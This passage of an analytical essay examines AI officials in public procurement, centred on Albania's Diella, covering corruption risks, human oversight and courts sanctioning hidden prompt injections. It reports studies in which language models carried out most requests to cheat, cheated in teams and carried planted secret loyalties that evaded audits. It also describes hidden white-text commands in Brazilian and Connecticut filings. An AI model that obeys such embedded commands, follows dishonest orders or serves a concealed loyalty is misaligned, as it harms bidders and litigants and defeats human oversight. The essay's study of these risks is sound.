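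Transparency International also expects fewer people to report abuse. Five clerks who handle bids may notice that one firm keeps winning. If software replaces them, there may be nobody left to notice, and staff who no longer do the work can lose the skill to recognise a rigged tender.

In September 2025, Kayser-Bril applied the argument to Diella in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Colluding with a bidder is risky for an official, but much less so when a system that nobody can audit picks the winner. Kayser-Bril warned that someone could interfere with the code or the training data "without leaving a trace". That seems too strong for the code, since ordinary software tools can record who changed which line and when. But the operator has to switch the recording on and keep the records out of reach of anyone they might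 incriminate.

Some critics in Albania go further. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. The known allegations don't support this, because they concern other AKSHI tenders.

### The points of control

Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that someone could deliberately program procurement systems to favour certain vendors. They could do so in at least six places.

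| Point of control | Who usually holds it | A corrupt change in the school roof tender |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or a contractor who adapts the model | The model learns to prefer bids that use one manufacturer's roofing |
| Instructions | The operator's IT staff | A new sentence rewards a certificate that only one firm holds |
| Scoring criteria | The procurement office | The minimum quality score goes up to 30 because the cheapest firm usually gets 29 |
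| Reference data | Whoever keeps the registers and past contract files | A rival's tax debt stays on file after it has paid |
| Access rights | The system administrator | A friend of one bidder can run draft bids through the scorer before the deadline |
| Updates | The developer issues them; the operator often decides when to switch | The town tries the old and new versions on the bids it has received, then keeps the one that favours its preferred firm |

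Bidders can normally see only the criteria. These are in the tender notice, so a rival can complain about an odd requirement before the deadline. A software update is perhaps the hardest change to challenge, because towns have good reasons to install new versions.

Corrupting the model's training would affect the most decisions, but it would be impractical for a roofing firm. A developer may sell the same model to thousands of customers, and few of its engineers would risk their careers over a local contract. The danger is more realistic if the developer's business partners also bid for public work, or if the town hires a contractor to train the model further on past awards, since the contractor can then choose the examples.

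Reference data will matter more if Albania introduces its planned company files, which would draw on public registers. A clerk at the tax office could then keep a firm out of a tender without tampering with the AI or meeting anyone from the procurement office.

The instructions are probably the easiest point to corrupt, and the change may not have to mention a bidder. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut research and marketing. Cuts would help the chief executive reach a profit target and collect a $250,000 bonus. The researchers varied only the two sentences in the standing instructions that named the person or body the model reported to. All versions told the model to be objective.

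When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 4.3 percent for models that reported to an outside auditor. Chance could fairly easily produce a gap this large (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no clear shift even when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up provides firmer evidence. Its four models all reported to the chief executive, and the shift was 12.2 points when he would receive the bonus but 4.2 when a colleague would. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the effect may differ in size in current ones. Still, a town might bias its scores just by telling the model that it reports to the mayor.

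### How people behave when a machine does the cheating

The displacement argument also depends on whether people with these controls would abuse them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so a person who always reported a six made 60 cents. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways.

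| How participants gave the order | Closest equivalent in a tender | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | An officer scores the bids | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | The town sets a fixed scoring formula | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | The town picks past awards for the model to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The town gives the model a general goal | About 15% |

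In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The 15 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as dishonest. But the main results held when they looked at the size of the false reports instead.

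This suggests that the most convenient way for a town to instruct a model is also the most tempting to abuse. An employee who would never write "give Firm A 38 points" might write "favour firms with strong local experience", knowing that the description fits Firm A.

In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents carried out 42 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for obeying, while GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

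A corrupt superior who needs a procurement officer's help has to find one who will agree, and any officer he asks may report him. If a model scores the bids instead, refusals set him back much less.

Warnings helped, but general reminders about honesty had little effect on most models. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and came at the end of the participant's request. In a town hall, the person who wants the system to cheat may also control whether the request includes that warning.

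The participants in these experiments stood to gain only cents, and they did not have to award contracts or collude with bidders. Köbis and colleagues also point out that an order to a machine may leave more evidence than an order to a person. As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

The compliance figures are also out of date, since they come from tests of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives some idea of how much newer models vary, though it measured cheating by AI agents in teams, which is different from obeying a dishonest order. When a teammate stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated.

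If models also vary widely in how readily they obey dishonest orders, choosing the model becomes another way to control the system. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A corrupt operator might choose a model in the same way. Even a model that refuses every openly dishonest request would offer limited protection, because a corrupt instruction, such as one to favor holders of a certain certificate, can look like ordinary policy.

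### Concealed loyalty

A developer, or someone inside the company, could also build a model that secretly favours one person, without telling customers. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as an orientation deliberately given to a model that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses secret loyalties alongside a more open danger, an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader. An AI official that took instructions only from the prime minister's office would be an example of this open loyalty.

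In the best-known incident, in July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. The incident shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users being told, though it doesn't show that anyone deliberately made the model loyal to him.

Experimental evidence is stronger on detection. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning models from the outside mostly missed a deliberately planted loyalty to one politician, while checks of the training data found it. This is a problem for a town, which can question a model but usually can't inspect its training data.

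*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to guard against than harmful goals that AI systems develop by accident. Investigators can try to catch whoever planted the loyalty, and they can test for loyalty to particular people, perhaps 25 of whom deserve high priority. A single culprit is also unlikely to have corrupted every developer's models, so a government can have rival developers' models check one another's work.

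The essay's list of possible beneficiaries is short because it mainly concerns people who might seize power over a country. In a local tender, any bidder or friend of the mayor could benefit. Comparing models would still help, but it would not reveal a corrupt sentence in the town's own instructions, because every model would receive the same sentence. Adding that sentence would also take far less effort than planting a loyalty in a model. Concealed loyalty is probably a minor risk in ordinary procurement corruption, though it deserves more attention when the possible beneficiary is a head of government or the developer.

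### Whether a few points are easier to guard

Supporters of AI officials can accept that corruption may move to the people who control the system and still prefer AI officials to human ones. A government can't assign an auditor to every procurement officer, but it can have two people approve each change to the one set of instructions the AI follows.

Whether replacing many officers with one AI system reduces corruption depends on how well the system is protected. Suppose a country has 1,000 officers who each handle ten tenders a year, and 2 percent of them rig every tender they handle, for a total of 200 out of 10,000. If one system handles all 10,000 and there is a 2 percent chance that someone has corrupted all its decisions, the expected number is again 200. The change reduces expected corruption only if safeguards keep that chance below 2 percent. It also replaces a steady amount of corruption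 with a small risk that all 10,000 tenders are rigged.

Evidence from Ukraine offers some support for central systems. Oxford Insights' *The next generation of anti-corruption tools* (2019) cites a 2016 survey of 300 entrepreneurs, in which 29 percent said they had encountered corruption on ProZorro, the national electronic procurement platform, compared with 54 percent under the old paper system. ProZorro also made procurement data public, which may explain part of the improvement. The survey would miss much of what the critics fear, because an entrepreneur notices when an official asks for money but not when somebody changes a scoring rule.

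The reply is strongest when the corrupt people are junior staff, whom an honest government can supervise. It is much weaker when the people at the top are corrupt, because they appoint the guards and now have fewer people to win over. Albania's prosecutors suspect the former heads of AKSHI rather than a few clerks, so having fewer control points could make corruption worse there.

### Evidence that would decide between the two

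Governments could settle much of this by introducing AI scoring in some offices before others and tracking which firms win contracts. If corruption moves to those who control the system, firms with friends in the local procurement office should win less often, while firms with ties to the operator or its suppliers should win more. If the supporters are right, both groups should win less often. Researchers would need company ownership records to identify these ties, and a dated log of every change to the system to check whether certain firms started winning after specific edits.

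Police records could help too, as they did in the Italian research on discretion. A shift in suspects from procurement officers to IT staff and contractors would support the critics' case, unless it happened only because the police had started looking harder at computer systems.

Albania can't supply this evidence yet because Diella doesn't score tenders. But a government could test its safeguards before using a model on real contracts. It could have someone plant biased sentences in a copy of the system's instructions and alter a few register entries, then measure how many of the changes the auditors find and how long they take.

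## The case that a public office needs an accountable person

Some lawyers object to AI officials because they see a public office as a set of duties that someone owes to the public, such as giving reasons, hearing both sides and declaring private interests. Parliaments, courts and superiors can enforce these duties because they can question, dismiss, sue and, in serious cases, jail the office-holder. On this view, an AI system can help the procurement officer score the school roof bids, but it cannot take her place.

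This argument is about the accountability term in Klitgaard's formula. If the officer loses her job for giving the contract to her brother's firm, her colleagues learn that they could lose theirs for doing the same, but switching off one language model would not deter others.

| Way to enforce a duty | Against the AI system | Against a person who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | It can write an explanation, which may not match what produced the score | She can explain the instructions and the checks, if she understands them |
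| Dismissal | The operator can switch it off or replace it | She loses her post and salary |
| A lawsuit | It owns nothing and cannot be a party | Usually the public body pays |
| Prison | No equivalent | Possible, if prosecutors can prove what she knew and did |

A special anti-corruption court had suspended Belinda Balluku, Albania's deputy prime minister and minister for infrastructure and energy, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court left the suspension in force, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). The government had argued that the suspension violated a minister's immunity, as the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 08 Date 06.02.2026* (2026) records. A court could order AKSHI to switch off Diella, which is software and has no immunity that could block the order, but nobody would lose a career as a result.

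### What Albania's Constitutional Court decided

The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister therefore had no constitutional basis: "A minister is accountable to citizens — something no algorithm can be."

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament took the matter to the Constitutional Court. They argued that the president's decrees had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority.

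The government won, but the Court reasoned that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the announcement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The full decision followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes its description of the virtual minister as an AI program without legal capacity, and reports that the Court considers Diella a tool for processing procurement data. The decrees have legal effect only on the prime minister.

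This is also why the request failed. The Court can review general rules, disputes between branches of the state, and the eligibility of constitutional office-holders. It found no general rule in the decrees and no office-holder whose eligibility it could examine. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute between branches because they were not a party to one. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

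The ruling should help a losing bidder if Diella ever scores tenders. No power can have passed to Diella, so a public body could hardly defend an unfair award by saying that the AI minister had made it. But the Court also said that the rules on incompatible functions, which stop ministers from holding certain other positions, do not apply to a virtual minister. Diella itself does not need such rules, but the people who write its scripts might have second jobs. Rules for ministers do not cover them, so any protection has to come from the ordinary rules for public employees.

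### What other courts and laws require

In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a complaint from teachers about the education ministry's software (judgment 2270). The teachers said it had assigned them to schools far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. The court welcomed automation in principle, partly because it keeps out the negligence or bad faith of human officials. But it treated the software as an administrative decision like any other, so the teachers and the judges had to be able to find out how it worked. It also held that officials exercise their discretion when they design the software, and critics of AI officials expect corruption to move to that stage.

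In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court added that software must not be the only basis for a decision, and that someone must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement. By that logic, software could reject a bid with a missing certificate but could not award the 40 points for quality.

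A public body cannot always avoid rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off at the end. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling concerns personal data, so it would protect a benefits claimant but not a company.

Courts can also make a public body pay for harm caused by its software. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Michigan introduced in 2013 that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a $20 million outcome in the claimants' case against the state agency and a separate, ongoing case against the system's suppliers. The money helps the victims,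 but it comes from the public budget, so it may not deter whoever chose the system.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, contains the most detailed legal duty of human oversight. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The article's stated aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, as *Better together* points out, but it does not include preventing corruption.

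The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in its Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The law postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Annex III includes systems that assess claims for public benefits and systems that help judges interpret facts and law. It does not include public procurement, so Article 14 would probably not cover the town's bid scorer. It would probably not cover Diella's planned work on tenders either, even if Albania were already in the EU.

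### Whether a named person can answer for a system

Human officials often escape accountability too. If a committee of five awards the roof contract, each member can say that she relied on the other four. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. After the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Rutte also led the next cabinet. A town that names one officer to answer for its scoring model might have clearer accountability than it had with the committee.

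Public administration already expects people to answer for work they did not do themselves. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for a clerk's mistake. Channels TV reported that the Albanian opposition leader Sali Berisha asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" The formal answer was the prime minister.

But a clerk has her own reason to behave, because she can lose her job too. She may also refuse a dishonest order, which human agents did far more often than GPT-4 in delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues. A person who answers for a model cannot count on either safeguard and must rely on her own control over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a sensible minimum standard, under which naming a manager is not enough if she neither understands the system nor can change it.

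The town's procurement officer would fail that test if she could see the scores but not the standing instructions. The head of IT can change the instructions but may know nothing about roofs. Prime Minister Rama has the power to stop Diella but presumably has little time to read its scripts. A town would need one person who can see the instructions, knows enough to judge them and has the authority to suspend the system.

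If it did, she would be the office-holder and the model would be her tool, even if it had an official title. The reply therefore justifies giving an AI system official work but does not show that the system can hold the office. It also depends on the person really controlling the outcome, which in most plans means human review.

### Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Under Albania's plan, a human procurement expert will review Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025).

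The best recent experiment on this kind of work is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). It gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers who help Californians apply for food stamps 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

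On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38 percent right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 points, to about the level of random guessing. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match).

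They also rejected some of the chatbot's correct suggestions. With a nearly perfect chatbot, they scored 76 percent, well below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, because they could not tell when to disagree.

These figures imply that, on such questions, a chatbot would help on average if it were right more than about a third of the time. That is encouraging for food stamp applicants but less relevant to corruption. A bidder who manipulates the scoring model makes it wrong about one particular contract, and the town's officer has to notice that error. The experiment suggests that she often wouldn't, though her job differs from answering multiple-choice questions and the participants were not government employees.

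Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The AI suggested issues to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer. The officials rated it highly, and their results were better than those in past cases. But officials who worked without the AI in the same trial did just as well and took no longer. A town that judged its new tender-scoring model only against last year's results could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from staff taking more care during a trial.

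Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice of a discriminatory system as often as that of a fair one, in about 55 percent of cases. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

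Training may help people resist incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed such advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9 percent. The cadets showed no similar advantage in accepting correct advice, so they may just have been more reluctant to change their minds.

The evidence that people over-rely on machines, a tendency known as automation bias, is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online participants with little reason to care. Earlier Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, did not find automation bias either. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on judges and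 concludes that AI advice has had at most modest effects on their pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Real officials sometimes ignore a system instead. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past. The caseworkers were at least using their own judgement, but this would not protect the town, because a manipulated bid would normally get a very high score.

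Review also gets worse when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A rule that makes the officer justify in writing every score she changes will therefore make it harder for a bribed officer to favour a firm, but it will also lead an honest one to leave more mistakes alone.

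*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, which is likely when outsiders can easily produce more of it. For example, two hundred bids of eighty pages each come to 16,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one officer would need about 530 hours to read them, or three months of full-time work.

Ben Green anticipated much of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people could not do what the policies required, and that the promise of oversight made faulty systems look acceptable. Walter (2023) proposed relying on human overseers only where somebody has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The newer experiments support that position better than the claim that human review never works.

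### Why reading the summary is not enough

A busy officer will be tempted to read the AI's summary of a bid instead of the bid. Suppose the tender requires a ten-year warranty, and page 61 of one bid limits it to two years. If the AI writes that the firm "offers the required warranty", the officer cannot detect the error from the summary alone, however carefully she reads it. The model may have made a mistake, or the firm may have hidden an instruction in the bid to leave out the limit.

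Reviewers can do much better when they can see the evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues had five language models check another model's work on 19 compliance tasks. The checkers could always see the evidence against a wrong answer, and they caught nearly every error. They also raised false alarms, often because they could not tell which option a piece of evidence belonged to. The reviewers were models, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a tired human officer would do.

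*LAAF* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the evidence, citations, clear criteria and information about uncertainty, so that they do more than sign. Page references would make checking the warranty much quicker. But the model chooses what to cite, so the officer should also read some pages it did not cite.

A system can also keep a whole bid away from her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the town sends her only the scores that the model marks as uncertain, she won't see a manipulated bid that the model confidently scores 39 out of 40. She also needs to see some bids chosen at random, and probably every winning bid on a large contract.

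### Designs that make review real

The simplest improvement is for the officer to read and score the bid before she sees the model's score. Otherwise the model's number may become her starting point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. If the officer gives 24 points for quality and the model gives 39, a colleague can look for the reason. Scoring bids separately takes up most of the time the model was supposed to save, so a town might do it only for large contracts and a random sample of small ones.

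A town can also plant test cases. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. The town could slip in bids with known faults and inflated AI scores, then remove them before anyone awards a contract. It would need more than a few, because an officer who misses 40 percent of errors still has about an 8 percent chance of catching all of them in a set of five, but practically no chance in a set of twenty.

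Planted errors are a better test of whether oversight is real than how often reviewers overrule the system, a sign used in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026). An officer who never changes a score may be careless, or the model may have made no mistakes. Planting some errors early probably helps because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

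The town can then expand the model's authority in stages, an approach Magesh and colleagues favour over a single decision to deploy or not. For the first few months, the model could score bids that officers have already judged, with no effect on the result. It could then score bids for small contracts under full review, and later under spot checks if reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors. Large contracts could stay under full review permanently. A new version of the model should go back to an earlier stage, since the old version's record does not show how the new one behaves.

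None of these designs has much of a track record in procurement. *LAAF* notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms were done in simulated conditions. A trial period can also miss corruption, because a firm that has found a way to fool the model has little reason to reveal it on a €20,000 repair when it could wait for the €2 million school. The town should therefore keep planting test cases after the trial ends, including in its largest tenders.

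## How manipulated input differs from a bribe in law and deterrence

A firm that pays a town's procurement officer €5,000 to raise its score commits a crime almost everywhere. If the firm instead tries to win the contract by hiding an instruction to the scoring model in its bid, it has not bribed anyone. Courts that have caught litigants and lawyers hiding such instructions have had to rely on rules other than bribery law.

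### What counts as a bribe

The UN Convention against Corruption, which nearly every country has joined, sets the common standard. Article 15 requires states to criminalise promising, offering or giving a public official an undue advantage, for the official's own benefit or someone else's, so that the official acts or refrains from acting in the course of official duties. States must also criminalise asking for or accepting such an advantage as an official. Article 16 requires states to criminalise offering bribes to officials of foreign states and international organisations to win or keep international business, but only to consider criminalising the acceptance of those bribes.

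Under both articles, a bribe requires an official, an undue advantage and an intended exchange. The Convention defines a public official as a person who holds a public office, performs a public function or provides a public service. A language model is not a person, even if it has an official title. Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella, a minister in name, as a program without legal capacity.

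The model also receives no advantage. Some people promise chatbots money in the hope of better answers, so a bidder might hide the line "you will receive €10,000 for full marks" in its bid. Nobody could collect that money, even though the offer looks like a bribe.

Only half of the intended exchange is present, because the firm wants to change an official decision but does not buy it from anyone. Unlike a bribed officer, who knows she is betraying the public, an officer who signs off a manipulated score believes she is doing her job, and nobody in the town hall has committed an offence.

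Paying an IT employee to change the model's instructions would be ordinary bribery, because the employee performs a public function. The gap in the law concerns submitters who manipulate the model without an insider's help.

### Other wrongs that come closer

| Wrong | What it normally requires | How well a hidden instruction fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ex parte contact | A message to the decision-maker about the case that the other side can neither see nor answer | Well in purpose, though the other side does receive the file |
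| Procedural fraud (Brazil) | Artificially altering a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or court expert | Disputed |
| Forgery | A document that is false about who made it or when | Badly, because the bid really is the firm's own |
| Fraud by false statement | An untrue or misleading claim | Badly for a bare command, well for an invented fact |
| Undue influence on a tender (EU) | An attempt to influence the buyer's decision improperly | Well |
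| Computer misuse | Access or changes to a system without permission | Uncertain, because the town invited the upload |
| Computer fraud | Improper input that causes a loss, with intent to gain | Well if it works, but a failed attempt causes no loss |

The main obstacle to prosecuting a firm for hiding text such as "give this bid full marks" in its bid is that a command is neither true nor false. A prosecutor would have an easier case if the hidden text claimed a safety award that the firm had never won. The lack of a human reader is a lesser obstacle. Britain's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 already treats getting a machine to accept a false document like getting a person to accept it, and its Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to an automated system.

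Germany made computer fraud a separate offence in 1986, partly because ordinary fraud required deceiving a person. The new offence covers unauthorised influence on data processing, which describes a hidden instruction quite well, but is complete only once someone suffers a financial loss.

For tenders, the best fit is probably the EU's 2014 procurement directive, which lets a public buyer exclude a firm that has tried to unduly influence the buyer's decision-making. The buyer doesn't have to wait for a criminal conviction or prove that the attempt worked. But the rule doesn't cover litigants or benefits claimants.

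CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the intelligence centre that advises judges in Brazil's Minas Gerais state courts, argues that existing law is enough to deal with hidden prompts. On its reading, a hidden prompt can count as bad-faith litigation, as an "act against the dignity of justice" (a wrong similar to contempt of court) and, in the worst cases, as the crime of procedural fraud. Acre's state courts adopted the note in July, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

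Procedural fraud carries three months to two years in prison, but Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls its use here controversial. One problem is that the offence requires altering something. CIJMG says the sender alters the document, but a lawyer who types hidden text into a new petition has arguably not altered anything that already existed. The two civil wrongs do not raise this problem, and Brazilian courts have based their fines on them.

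### The ruling in Pará

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. Their client was claiming R$842,500.87 from an employer who had allegedly never registered him. The text instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other command it received.

The employer, as defendant, is the party that contests the petition, so the wording seems aimed mainly at software that the employer's lawyer might use. According to *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (CONPEDI, 2026), a volume of Brazilian conference papers that cites the ruling by page, the judge saw a wider threat, both to the other side's AI and, at least in theory, to the court's own drafting. The court uses Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection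 in a Document* reports that the lawyers denied trying to influence the court and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

Accounts differ on who or what caught the text. eDiscovery Today says the court's AI tool flagged and blocked it. Sagin says the court noticed irregularities in the document. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* describes a clerk who changed the font colour. CONPEDI's account, which follows the ruling most closely, says the text came to light while the court was processing the petition with Galileu, and that changing the font colour made it readable. This fits either a software alert followed by a manual check or a clerk noticing something odd in Galileu's output, but it does not support eDiscovery Today's claim that the software blocked the text.

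The judge relied on articles 5 and 77 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. Article 5 requires good faith from everyone who takes part in a case, and article 77 allows a fine of up to 20 percent of the claim for an act against the dignity of justice. He set the fine at 10 percent, about R$84,250, which the two lawyers owe jointly to the federal government.

He also held that the wrong was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not any software followed its instructions. Bribery law works the same way, since offering a bribe is a crime even if the official refuses it. His holding mattered in Parauapebas because the employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for an AI to weaken. The worker won part of his claim on the merits.

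The most contested part of the ruling is who has to pay the fine. Article 77 exempts lawyers from this fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent clients, and that sabotaging the court's work is not representation. The article in CONPEDI's volume accepts this reasoning for such an extreme case. But it also reports that other scholars fear direct fines will weaken a basic protection for the profession, and it warns that judges could start to treat whatever they dislike as outside a lawyer's role. The worry seems reasonable, because a judge who believes someone has just tried to trick her court is less likely to be detached when deciding where advocacy ends.

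### The ruling in Bahia

In the Bahia case, a lawyer appealed to the state's regional labour court, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, on behalf of a worker who wanted overtime pay. The last page had a one-line instruction in white text, under the lawyer's details, to grant every request in the appeal.

According to the ruling, staff found the text after Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted part of the line. They pasted the appeal into Microsoft Word, where they could read the whole sentence, and the court's IT department confirmed the finding.

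The court fined the lawyer 10 percent of the claim for bad-faith litigation, under articles 80 and 81 of the same code, and R$30,000 for an act against the dignity of justice, under article 77. The judge in charge of the case wanted to fine the worker as well, but two colleagues outvoted her because he had taken no part in the scheme. The court ignored the hidden line, judged the appeal on the evidence and awarded the worker overtime.

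It reported the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors, and mentioned procedural fraud and intrusion into a computer device as possible crimes. Intrusion looks like the weaker charge, because the lawyer was entitled to file the document that contained the text.

The appeal is dated 6 May, six days before the Pará ruling, so the case doesn't show that the first fine failed to deter. The court did note that others had found hidden commands in filings elsewhere in Brazil, including at the Superior Court of Justice.

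### A Connecticut court that used no AI

A Connecticut judge punished a litigant for trying to manipulate AI, even though the attempt could not have worked. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026 he filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI reviewing the document to agree with him and help reverse an earlier decision against him.

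Someone at the court noticed unusual blank space in the filing, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Judge Walter Spader Jr. warned Elliott, who then hid jokes and a link to a SpongeBob clip in later filings. Elliott said he had been auditing the court for secret use of AI. He argued that the hidden text would reveal any such use and do no harm if there was none. But he instructed the AI to take his side, when he could have tested for it by telling it to print a harmless code word.

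Spader replied that the attempt's failure "to strike a target does not excuse its impropriety". He compared the attempt to a lie that the intended victim never reads, and to sending an automated agent to communicate covertly with a juror. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that he likened the hidden text to ex parte contact because the other side could neither see nor answer it.

The comparison is imperfect because Elliott's opponents had received the same file and could have found the text by copying it into another program. But lawyers should not have to search an opponent's filings for invisible writing. The comparison is also practical, because a court that treats the secret message itself as the wrong does not have to work out whether an AI read it or what the AI would have done.

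On 6 August Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically, but Elliott can continue the case on paper. The legal basis is less specific than in Brazil. Alston & Bird and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* both explain the sanction by citing the integrity of proceedings and the duty of candour, and neither names a rule against manipulating AI. The likely basis is the inherent power of American courts to discipline misconduct in their own cases.

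The sanction is meant to make a repeat impossible rather than expensive. Elliott objected that a scanner could still pick up faint grey text from a printed page. His objection is reasonable, though a person would also be more likely to see the text.

### How large a sanction has to be

A submitter who weighs costs and benefits will be deterred when

detection probability × sanction > success probability × gain

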